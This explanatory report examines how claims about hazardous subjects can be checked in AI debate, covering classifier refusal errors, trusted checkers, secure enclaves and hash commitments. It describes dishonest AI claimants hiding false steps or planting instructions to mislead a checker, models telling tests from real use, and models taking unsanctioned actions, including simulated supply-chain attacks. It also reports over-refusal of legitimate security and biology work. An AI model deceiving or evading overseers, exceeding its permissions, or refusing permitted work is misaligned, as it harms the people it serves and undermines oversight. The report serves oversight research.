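Much of the knowledge in these fields is also dual-use, so the same facts can help or harm. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. The usual reply is to make the exclusion narrower. Linder and colleagues would judge each request by its technical content. They would weigh how much it would advance an attack, and how much harm that attack could do, against its value to defenders and how often they need it. In their example, a user might ask a model to check a piece of code for syntax errors, look for common security flaws, write attacks on those flaws, or also find targets and attack them. A ban on security questions would exclude everything after the syntax errors, but a rule based on content could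 still allow the search for flaws. However, somebody would have to classify every request. When Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, all three refused one and complied with the other because the opening words differed.

Finally, a claimant may call an awkward question hazardous to avoid answering it. Designers can prevent this by having someone else decide whether the question is hazardous before the claimant replies. But the claimant still chooses how to argue, and can make its conclusion depend on a doubtful step in an excluded subject, where no one can question it. The arbiter could reject any argument that depends on an excluded subject. That would remove the incentive to hide weak steps there, but it would also reject an honest claimant's argument that a vaccine is safe if one step depended on how the virus grows.

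### Who draws the line

At present, AI developers mostly draw the line between safe and dangerous subjects themselves, and they enforce it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic trains its biology classifier to apply rules that the company writes. In August 2026 it announced that it had rewritten the rules with advice from inside and outside experts, and that in its tests biology questions now triggered a switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch. The company did not say how many hazardous questions the new classifier misses.

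Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which its security classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. The company also acknowledged that its newest security classifier flags more harmless coding work than the previous one. Blocking this broadly may be reasonable for a public product whose misuse could be catastrophic, but in a debate it would let debaters refuse many harmless questions.

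Developers set very different limits on what their models will answer. Marshall and colleagues gave 398 hazardous prompts to 52 models, and refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. When they retested four of the models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate had stayed the same. An arbiter who sees one of these models refuse learns little about whether the answer would have been dangerous, since the same model might have answered the month before.

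Outsiders can't easily inspect the line between safe and dangerous subjects either. Marshall and colleagues found one hazardous theme on which most models answered every prompt, and they withheld its name for safety. With a precise public list of what is too dangerous to discuss, an attacker would know where to look, so the list itself may have to be kept secret.

### Harmless questions blocked, hazardous ones missed

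A classifier can block a harmless question or miss a hazardous one, and the published tests differ in which error they measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives false-alarm rates for an earlier generation of filters on two sets of chemistry questions, from the general exam MMLU and the much harder GPQA. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that students made while defending computer networks in a competition. The models dated from 2024.

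Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested for both errors. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task concerns molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as an antivenom would. One fictional task is a request to produce an unnamed protein that only the attached data file identifies as a toxin. They ran 16 combinations of model and software three times on each task. Marshall and colleagues also tested for both errors, adding 144 harmless prompts to their 398 hazardous ones.

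| Test | Legitimate requests refused | Hazardous requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 1.50% (MMLU chemistry), 26.05% (GPQA chemistry) | Not measured on these questions |
| Campbell and colleagues | 12.2% overall, 43.8% for making systems more secure | No hazardous requests in the test |
| Marshall and colleagues | About 0% to 23.7%, depending on the model | 3.6% to 94.4% |
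| Wintermute and colleagues | 7% to 74%, depending on the combination | 38% to 99% |

The ranges in the table don't show the trade-off between catching hazardous prompts and answering harmless ones. In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the fewest hazardous prompts but also refused the most harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models refused were close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous. The trade-off isn't fixed, however. When Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on hazardous prompts, its answers to harmless ones hardly changed.

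Wintermute and colleagues found that most of the combinations they tested refused routine research more often than concealed hazards. They also found a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates, which they attribute to filters that react to the wording of a request. For GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused only 4%. The reported miss rates are somewhat too high because runs that produced no usable output counted as not refused. The hazards were also deliberately hidden, which made these tasks harder to catch than openly dangerous questions.

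A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model distinguishes well between dual-use and harmless prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Youden's J, which here is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score of the 19 models, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Because the dual-use prompts also described legitimate research, the score doesn't show whether a model was right to refuse them.

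Each false alarm during cross-examination withholds a harmless step of the argument. If a filter has an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless step, an honest argument with twenty such steps gets through intact about 67% of the time. At the 26% rate for hard chemistry questions, only about one such argument in 400 would. Testing an expert claim usually requires expert questions, so the higher rate may be more relevant.

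False alarms also help dishonest claimants, who need to hide only one false step. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5% of defensive requests containing words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of those without them. The models also refused 21.8% of requests that stated the user's authority to do the work, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. A claimant that knows what triggers the filter could word a false but harmless step so that the filter blocks it.

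Leaving out dangerous subjects also makes claims about a model's abilities harder to verify. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 reduced its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A tester who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate what the model can do without those safeguards.

A miss does a different kind of damage by putting hazardous detail into a transcript that the questioner and the arbiter both read. Long exchanges make both errors more likely to matter. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a test of a biology filter on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. The filter, which looked at each turn separately, had flagged 51.1% of the conversations at the first turn and 97.8% by the third. The extra turns that helped it catch attackers would also give it more chances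 to interrupt an honest claimant.

Asking a system to examine the content as well as the wording might reduce both errors. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge a task instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% before. The sample was small because the provider's filters stopped many of the runs, and the models still missed most of the hazards.

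### How experts drew the line for bird flu

Human experts could read everything in the two H5N1 papers of 2011 and take months to decide what to withhold. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, feared that a hostile group or government could use the papers to make a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

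In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the members thought the danger outweighed the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and wild bird monitoring. They asked the journals to leave out the mutations and methods needed to repeat the work. In this report's terms, they accepted publication of the claim but wanted single steps withheld. The board could only advise, since it had no legal power over publication.

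The mutations were also useful to defenders, because people monitoring birds would want to know which changes to look for. The plan was therefore to give the full details to authorised researchers, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. But Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* reports that many people read the export-control rules as allowing the papers to appear in full or not at all. Flu researchers paused their experiments in January 2012, planning to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

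The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the researchers had revised their manuscripts, and both papers then appeared in full, but the disagreement continued. David Relman, a board member who had opposed full publication, later praised a laboratory that withheld the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin, although he hoped such cases would stay rare. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu studies, thought scientists should share their work openly with very few exceptions, and that the laboratory should have waited until it could publish everything. Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

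The board split over one of the revised papers, even though its members were experts who could read all of it. A classifier has to make a similar decision about every question in a debate, almost instantly and usually with less context.

### Leaving a subject out of training or out of use

Designers can exclude a subject while they train a system by debate, when people put it to use, or at both stages. Excluding it from training keeps hazardous detail away from human raters and removes the reward for disclosing it. Excluding it from use stops the system from making claims about the subject at all, so nobody has to rely on its honesty there. (Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the text that a model learns from, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for their most dangerous set. That is an attempt to keep the model from having the knowledge in the first place.)

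It is risky to exclude a subject from training but allow it in use, because users would have to assume that honesty learned on harmless subjects carries over to the excluded one. Imagine one system that is honest about everything and another that is honest only about subjects it may be questioned on. If no training debate touches an excluded subject, the two systems can give the same answers and earn the same score, so training can't favour the honest one.

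UK AISI avoids relying on this assumption. Its sketch limits the assistant to a chosen set of subjects during use, and developers monitor the questions to keep them within that set. UK AISI warns that even on those subjects, a system may behave differently after training. It proposes continuing to debate the system's answers during use and regularly retraining it on the results. This can't be done for an excluded subject, because there are no debates about it to learn from.

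The debate experiments described earlier measured how accurately judges ruled, not whether a system trained to be honest on some subjects stayed honest on others. A developer could test whether honesty carries over by leaving a harmless subject out of the debates and later checking the system's answers about it. Honest answers would be encouraging, but the system might still behave differently on subjects where it has learned that it may refuse to explain itself.

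## Who could be trusted to see the withheld evidence?

To check claims about dangerous subjects, somebody other than the claimant has to see the evidence. In American criminal courts, the judge can already read secret material that is kept from the public. In AI oversight, a trusted checker would see the withheld steps but report only a verdict. The checker could be a person, an official body or an isolated computer system.

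### A verdict without the evidence

The procedure adds a private channel to an ordinary debate:

1. The questioner disputes a step, and the claimant refuses to show it in the open exchange.
2. The claimant sends the step to the checker over a separate channel, along with any earlier entries it depends on.
3. The checker decides whether the step is right and whether it really contains hazardous detail.
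4. The checker returns a short verdict, such as "correct", "wrong" or "not hazardous". The arbiter rules on that basis, and a claimant whose step isn't hazardous has to show it to everyone.

In the earlier sum, the claimant withheld its third number and the total beside it. The checker would see that 11 plus 5 is not 17 and report "wrong". The arbiter would then reject the claim without seeing the 5 or the 17. For an honest claimant whose third number was 6, the checker would report "correct".

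The private channel also makes a refusal to answer informative again, because an honest claimant may have a good reason to keep a recipe from the public but not from a checker who has permission to read it. The arbiter can therefore count a refusal to the checker as a loss, which also exposes a claimant that never worked out the step. A questioner with a hazardous objection can use the same channel to send the checker the flaw that it can't describe in public, and the checker reports whether the flaw is real.

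This brings back an arbiter, but the checker judges only a single step and doesn't have to decide how dangerous the whole finding is or whether a developer should release the model.

The checker doesn't have to be very accurate either. Suppose it rejects a share f of true steps and passes a share m of false ones. When a dispute comes down to a withheld step, a true claim passes with probability 1 − f and a false claim with probability m. The debate protocol described earlier needs 1 − f to be above one half and m to be below it. No rule for accepting unreadable steps could meet both conditions, but a checker that is wrong 20% of the time in each direction meets them easily. A majority vote of three such checkers would pass only 10.4% of false steps if their mistakes were independent, although each extra checker is another person or machine that could leak the secret.

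A claimant could cheat by showing the checker a sound step while its public argument depends on a different one. To prevent this, the claimant should have to commit to the wording of the step before anyone disputes it, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of the text. The designer also has to limit the number of verdicts on any one claim, because a long series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret piece by piece.

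### Four possible checkers

The main candidates are government institutes, contracted experts, a second AI model, and an AI model that runs in secure hardware and is then erased. They have different weaknesses:

| Checker | Competence | Independence | Secrecy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High where it can hire specialists | No fee from the developer, but often needs its consent | Can vet staff, but must also secure its own tests | Limited by staff |
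| Contracted experts | High if the expert suits the step | Weak if the developer hires them | Depends on each person | Lowest |
| Second AI model | May match the claimant's | Weak if the two models are related | Depends on who can read its logs | High |
| AI in secure hardware | As for a second model | As for a second model, but both sides can confirm which model ran | Strong if the hardware and software are sound | High once the parties agree on the set-up |

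Government institutes already see things that the public can't. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess the safety of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws. Within a week, the institute publicly warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic was already saying much the same, so the episode is better evidence of the institute's speed than of its independence. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI capabilities that may threaten national security, according to ExecutiveGov.

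These institutes depend on the companies they check. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and a developer that can withdraw its cooperation has some influence over what the institute says. An institute's own tests can also cause harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, models from both companies took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests. An institute that can't contain the systems it tests may not be a safe place to store dangerous findings, although nothing suggests that withheld evidence leaked. On 1 October 2026 the institute published an account of the security changes it had made since the incident and the work that remained.

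Contracted experts are the most flexible choice, because a developer or regulator can look for someone who knows the exact type of program or virus. Their independence depends on who hires them. The contractors who reviewed Mythos's severity ratings, for example, worked for the company that built the model.

A second AI model can check thousands of steps without getting tired and may be as capable as the claimant. But if both models come from the same developer, they may miss the same errors. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. The claimant also writes the withheld step, and almost nobody else reads it, so a dishonest claimant could fill it with arguments or instructions designed to mislead the checker.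 Letting a copy of the questioner into the private channel would help, as long as the designer erases that copy afterwards.

### A checker that forgets

An operator can erase an AI system after it has seen a dangerous method, whereas a human expert can't unlearn one. To make the erasure credible, engineers use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Each party compares this fingerprint with the one it expects before sending anything in. The chip also encrypts its memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when the enclave stops. As long as the software is sound, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer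 would have to collude to read the contents.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI model in such an environment as a neutral third party. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the question and the permitted answers, and the model keeps no memory of what it reads. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a firm stores its customers' data insecurely. The model reads the firm's code and database and can answer only yes or no. A checker for withheld steps would work in the same way.

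Several groups have built parts of this. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a trial of a secure enclave with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used harmless stand-ins. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced UK AISI's secret questions. Drafting, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time. The enclave then shut down and deleted what was left.

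*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests a model in an enclave and publishes the score with the chip's signature, so users can later confirm they are talking to the model that was tested. The researchers used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they had to compress further. In the enclave, it produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics chip produced 202 a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The researchers expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

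In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still said that mutually confidential testing had worked on one small language model and needed to become much more efficient. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The outside testers were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American auditing nonprofit. AVERI's questions came from an unused reserve and covered subjects such as cyberattacks and biological hazards. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that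 protect both developers' and data owners' secrets.

Some of this secrecy still depended on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues decided that replacing all of the company's proprietary code would take too much engineering, so the testers couldn't inspect everything that ran in the enclave, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that owns the cloud, but here that company was Google, which also owned the model under test and provided the service that verified the chip's signature.

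The trial's enclave hid one organisation's questions and another's model, but AVERI's own staff read and judged the answers, so they would have seen any hazardous detail in them. None of these projects built an AI checker that reads a dangerous step, gives a verdict and is then deleted.

The fullest treatment of that idea is *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an economic model of an inventor who has to describe an invention to sell it, but gives it away by describing it. In the model, the inventor's AI agent describes the invention to the buyer's agent inside an enclave. If the agents agree on a price, the buyer receives the invention. If not, the enclave deletes the session. With perfect security and faithful agents, the inventor's best choice is to disclose everything. A checker for hazardous claims would need a stricter rule, under which the enclave always deletes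 the session and releases only the verdict.

Stephenson and colleagues also consider enclaves that can fail. The parties divide the secret among several providers, so that k of them must collude to read it. Suppose that each colluding provider has an independent chance p of being caught. Then all k escape with a chance of (1 − p)ᵏ and share the secret's value ω. Otherwise each pays a penalty C. Colluding doesn't pay as long as

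ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.5, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to C, and a group of three can hold one worth up to 21C. This result is less reassuring for hazardous detail, because the formula measures a secret by what thieves could gain from it, and a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could harm the public far more than it would benefit any thief. A fine may also fail to deter someone who wants to cause that harm.

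Another problem is that a weak checker may reject correct claims. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle in which no two connected points of a network may have the same colour. The model was right about 83% of the solutions it approved, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. A debate that relied on this checker would reject most true claims. Newer models would probably do better. The team also noticed that the models they tried were more likely to write a correct program for checking a colouring than to check it correctly themselves, so it would make sense to let the checker run programs inside the enclave.

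The claimant also has to know it is talking to the real checker, or an attacker could pose as one and ask for the recipe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how well models handle this by having ten of them play an inventor's agent in a simulated sale. A judge scored how much each model gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
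|---|---|
| The prompt said it was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| The prompt said it was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| The prompt said so, and a tool confirmed it | 0.468 |
| The prompt said so, but the tool reported a failed check | 0.091 |

On average, the models disclosed almost as much after an unsupported assertion as after confirmation. But individual models differed widely. Confirmation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.237 to 0.640 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.531. The secrets were invented and no real enclave was involved, so the models might be more careful with hazardous details. Even so, a designer shouldn't leave the decision to the claimant. Ordinary software can verify the chip's signature and open the private channel only if it is valid.

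### What an attestation should say

The public learns the checker's verdict through an attestation, a statement about evidence the public can't see. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, which scores developers' reports on tests of what models know about chemical and biological weapons. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's attestation in the report.

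STREAM asks for an attestation "relevant to this information". A checker could meet that wording with one sentence confirming that it had received the material, which would tell readers almost nothing. To be informative, an attestation should state:

- what the checker saw, and, if it was a sample, who chose it;
- which version of the model the evidence concerns, and which safeguards were active;
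- what question the checker answered, and what finding would have counted against the claim;
- the verdict, any disagreement among the reviewers, and how long they had;
- how often the checker is wrong on cases with known answers;
- who chose and paid the checker, and whether the developer could have stopped publication.

The first four items adapt criteria that STREAM applies to developers' own reports. Readers need the error rate to judge how much to trust the verdict. Suppose half of all claims are false, and a checker approves 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A claim it approves then has about an 83% chance of being true. If the checker approves everything, the chance stays at 50%, even though the attestation might use the same words.

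A statement can be informative without revealing anything dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample test question with the hazardous parts blacked out and state how it ranks in difficulty among the other questions, so readers learn how demanding the test was.

Government institutes already publish findings of this kind. On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. That summary contains nothing an attacker could use. To judge how serious the finding is, readers also need to know how often the model did this, which version the institute tested and which safeguards were active.

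A test run with safeguards on measures the safeguards as well as the model, but an attacker who gets past them can use the model without that protection. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both with and without safeguards. Only the developer can switch them off, so outside checkers need its help to test the model without them.

Developers' own accounts can leave out a lot. Anthropic published how often its contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings. STREAM calls for this kind of figure when a model grades answers, but a review by a developer's own contractors isn't an attestation as STREAM defines it. Anthropic also didn't say how many hazardous questions its new biology classifier missed. An outside checker could have published that number without revealing any of the questions.

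STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if the tests or conclusions are badly flawed. An attestation can provide assurance about the tests and conclusions only if the checker examined the evidence directly.

### How many steps need checking?

A checker doesn't have to read every withheld step to discourage lying. The following calculation is an illustration with invented values. Suppose an undetected lie earns the claimant 1 point, a detected lie costs it L points, and making no claim earns 0. The checker audits a share q of withheld steps, chosen at random, and misses a share m of the lies it reads. The chance of catching a given lie is q(1 − m), so a lie earns on average

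1 × [1 − q(1 − m)] − L × q(1 − m) = 1 − q(1 − m)(1 + L)

Lying stops paying when this is below zero, which means that

q > 1 / ((1 − m)(1 + L))

With L = 9 and m = 0.2, q must exceed 1 / (0.8 × 10), or 12.5%. Other values give very different results:

| Cost of a detected lie (L) | Checker misses 20% of lies | Checker misses 50% | Checker misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | Impossible | Impossible |
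| 9 | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 99 | 1.25% | 2% | 5% |

A large penalty can make up for a poor checker, but it also falls on honest claimants whom the checker wrongly accuses. If the checker audits 12.5% of steps and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones it reads, an honest claimant whose argument has twenty withheld steps has about a 12% chance of being falsely accused. At L = 99, that risk would be ruinous, and an honest system might learn to avoid dangerous subjects. A second reading before any penalty would reduce the risk.

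The formula also assumes that the claimant can't predict which steps the checker will read. If it can, it will lie only in the others. This worry is realistic because the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The claimant should therefore have to submit every withheld step to a sealed store before somebody else draws the sample.

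Random checks that are frequent enough to deter lying can still miss most lies. At q = 12.5% and m = 0.2, the checker catches only one lie in ten. That may be enough in training, where the same situation recurs thousands of times, but it is not enough for a single claim on which a government or a hospital will act. Somebody should check every claim of that kind and use random checks only for claims that matter less.

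### Leaks, payment and expertise

Any trusted checker could leak the evidence. If ten people have each read a secret, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is nearly 10%. Auditing only a sample reduces how much the checkers see, and an enclave can replace them altogether. But Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. They suggest running the same check on hardware from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which result to believe. This protects the verdict but weakens secrecy, because an attacker who breaks into any one of the machines can read the evidence. A leaked software flaw is dangerous only until the maintainers fix it and users install the patch, but a leaked method for altering a pathogen stays dangerous. For the worst cases in biology, it may therefore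 be better to have no checker and leave the claim unproven.

Whoever pays the checker may also influence the verdict. Even if every checker is honest, a developer can ask several and publish the verdict it likes. If three checkers each independently miss 20% of false claims, there is a 49% chance that at least one will approve a given false claim. Trask and colleagues mention a company that did something similar with an ordinary benchmark, testing 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing the best score. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the checker itself, setting a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, and publishing every verdict.

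Government institutes avoid the problem of fees, and a legal right of access would end their dependence on the developer's goodwill. But a government may have its own reasons to keep a finding quiet, such as wanting to use a software flaw for espionage. CEPA notes that governments around the world don't want to rely on either classified American assessments or the companies' own claims. Checkers from two countries would be harder to influence, but more people would know the secret.

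There may also be too few experts, but the random sample reduces their work. If a thousand withheld steps each take an hour to check, auditing 12.5% of them takes 125 hours. AI checkers could read everything first, and human experts could then check a random sample and the cases on which the AI checkers disagreed. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, so faster computers won't remove all of the work. A standard agreement that covers many claims would reduce the effort per claim.

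The hardest case is when the checker is less capable than the claimant. In software, the checker can often test a claim without understanding the step, by running the attack on an isolated copy of the program. It can also hold a private debate, in which a capable questioner points to the error and the checker examines only that point. Both methods are less useful for a pathogen. The only direct test is an experiment that may be too dangerous to perform, and a private debate still ends in a judgement on which experts may disagree, as the bird flu board did in its split vote.

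A designer could measure m by planting false steps and counting how many the checker misses. But people or weaker systems would have written those steps, and a more capable claimant may produce lies that are much harder to spot. A checker that misses 20% of the planted lies could miss nearly all of the claimant's best ones. With L = 9, if it misses 90% or more of those, even checking every step would not deter the claimant from lying.

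## Can the check wait until the detail is harmless?

A trusted checker is necessary only while the evidence is dangerous. The details of a software flaw lose most of their value to attackers once users have installed a patch, so the claimant can then publish its proof for anyone to check. This approach, called delayed disclosure, makes the arbiter wait but eventually lets it verify the claim without relying on a checker.

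### How a software flaw loses its danger

Security researchers have a version of this called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer, allows a fixed time for a patch, and then publishes the technical details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, has long given maintainers 90 days. It introduced deadlines because it worried that patches took too long to reach users (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team counted 1,927 flaws from February 2015 to mid-2019 under a rule that added a 14-day grace period. Maintainers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published details of the other 60 with no patch available.

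Publishing those 60 put users at risk, but a firm deadline helps verification because everyone knows in advance when the evidence will appear. If publication depended on the patch alone, a maintainer who never fixed the flaw would also prevent anyone from checking the claim. In 2025 the team began a trial of announcing the deadline publicly. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor, the product and the date the 90 days ran out (Willis, 2025).

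Users are still at risk after a patch comes out, because they need time to install it and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the maintainer changed. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before it published the details. It dropped that wait in November 2026 because, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), language models now turn a patch into a working attack so quickly that the team treats the time needed as zero. On that view, the most dangerous period for users begins when the patch comes out, and withholding the report does little to protect them.

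### What a hash commitment shows

While everyone waits, the claimant could change its story. It might announce a flaw in April, find out it isn't real, and in July present a different one as the flaw it had meant all along.

A cryptographic hash prevents this substitution. It is a string of characters that a public formula computes from a document. Anyone who runs the formula on the same document gets the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good formula, recovering an unknown document from its string, or finding two documents with the same string, would take an unrealistic amount of computing time. The formula Anthropic uses, SHA-3-512, always produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters, however long the document is.

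To make a hash commitment, the claimant writes out the withheld step in full, publishes a hash of the document and keeps the document secret. Once the danger has passed, the claimant releases the document, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that this exact document existed when the claimant published the hash.

A match doesn't show that the content is true. In the earlier sum, the liar could publish a hash of its page with the false total on it, and a reader couldn't tell from the hashes which claimant was honest. The reader could notice the error only after the liar released the page. A claimant that never worked out the step could also publish a hash of nonsense, although it couldn't later replace the nonsense with something better.

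Short secrets need an extra precaution. If the claimant hashed only the digit 6, anyone could hash all ten digits and see which one matched. Claimants usually prevent this by adding a long random number to the secret before hashing it, then releasing both together. A detailed bug report is normally too long and specific for anyone to guess.

Selective release is harder to prevent. A claimant could commit to a hundred guesses and open only the one that turned out to be right. Readers can detect this only if all hundred hashes stay on public record, so that they can count the unopened ones. The mathematics also doesn't force a claimant to open anything. As with random audits, the deterrent depends on how many of the documents somebody examines, so a dishonest claimant would try to keep its false ones closed.

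A questioner that has found a flaw it can't safely describe can also use a commitment. It can publish a hash of the description, report the flaw privately, and release the description after the flaw is patched. A questioner that only pretended to have found a flaw would have nothing convincing to release. The arbiter still has to decide what to do before the release.

### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has used commitments since it announced Mythos in April 2026. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the company published SHA-3 hashes of various flaws and attacks and promised to replace them with links to the documents. In May it opened a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry is the hash of one finding's details, and Anthropic adds information to it as disclosure proceeds:

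| Stage | What the entry shows |
|---|---|
| Maintainer not yet told | Hash and date of commitment |
| Report sent to the maintainer | Also the status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| Disclosure period over | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug |
| Withdrawn before release | Hash and date of commitment, struck through |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to verify a released finding. The reader follows the link from the ledger to the finding's page, downloads the committed document, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares it with the one in the ledger. The document's fields are in a fixed order with no spaces between them, because one stray space would change the hash. They identify the project and the version of the code, locate and describe the flaw, and list the steps for reproducing it. The document also records the severity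 ratings from when Anthropic computed the hash. If a reviewer later changes a rating, the page shows both the old and new values. The document includes a hash of the attack program instead of the program itself, so Anthropic could later prove which program it had.

The rules on withdrawal help prevent selective release. Anthropic never removes a hash. If it edits a finding's details, the new version gets its own entry and the old one stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn. So readers can count the withdrawn commitments, though they may never learn what some of them contained.

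The dates are weaker evidence. In May, Anthropic presented the ledger as a way to prove a finding's existence and commitment date without revealing its content. Anthropic cautions in the November version that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A hash proves only that the document existed by the time the hash became public. To confirm a date, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time. The May description also slightly overstated what the ledger can prove about a finding's existence, because a hash can prove that a bug report exists but not that the bug is real.

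### What the figures support

Evidence that the bugs are real has to come from people who have read the reports. The dashboard counts how many findings have reached each stage:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
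| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

These numbers are good evidence for one claim, that most of the findings are correct. Security firms reproduced thousands of them and judged more than nine in ten to be real. "Real" is a fairly generous category, since it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

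The patches are fewer but in some ways better evidence, because maintainers don't work for Anthropic and have no reason to fix a bug that isn't there. Anthropic calls them a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, though a slow one. But in June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* pointed to several cases in which the patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, which suggests that someone else had found it. Anthropic's glossary now defines a finding as patched only if the fix came after the report. The dashboard also counts 3,635 acknowledgements, but these show only that a maintainer replied.

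Nearly two thirds of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, and according to the dashboard, some may be false alarms. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November because the company had found that many of its reported flaws were duplicates and had withdrawn some others.

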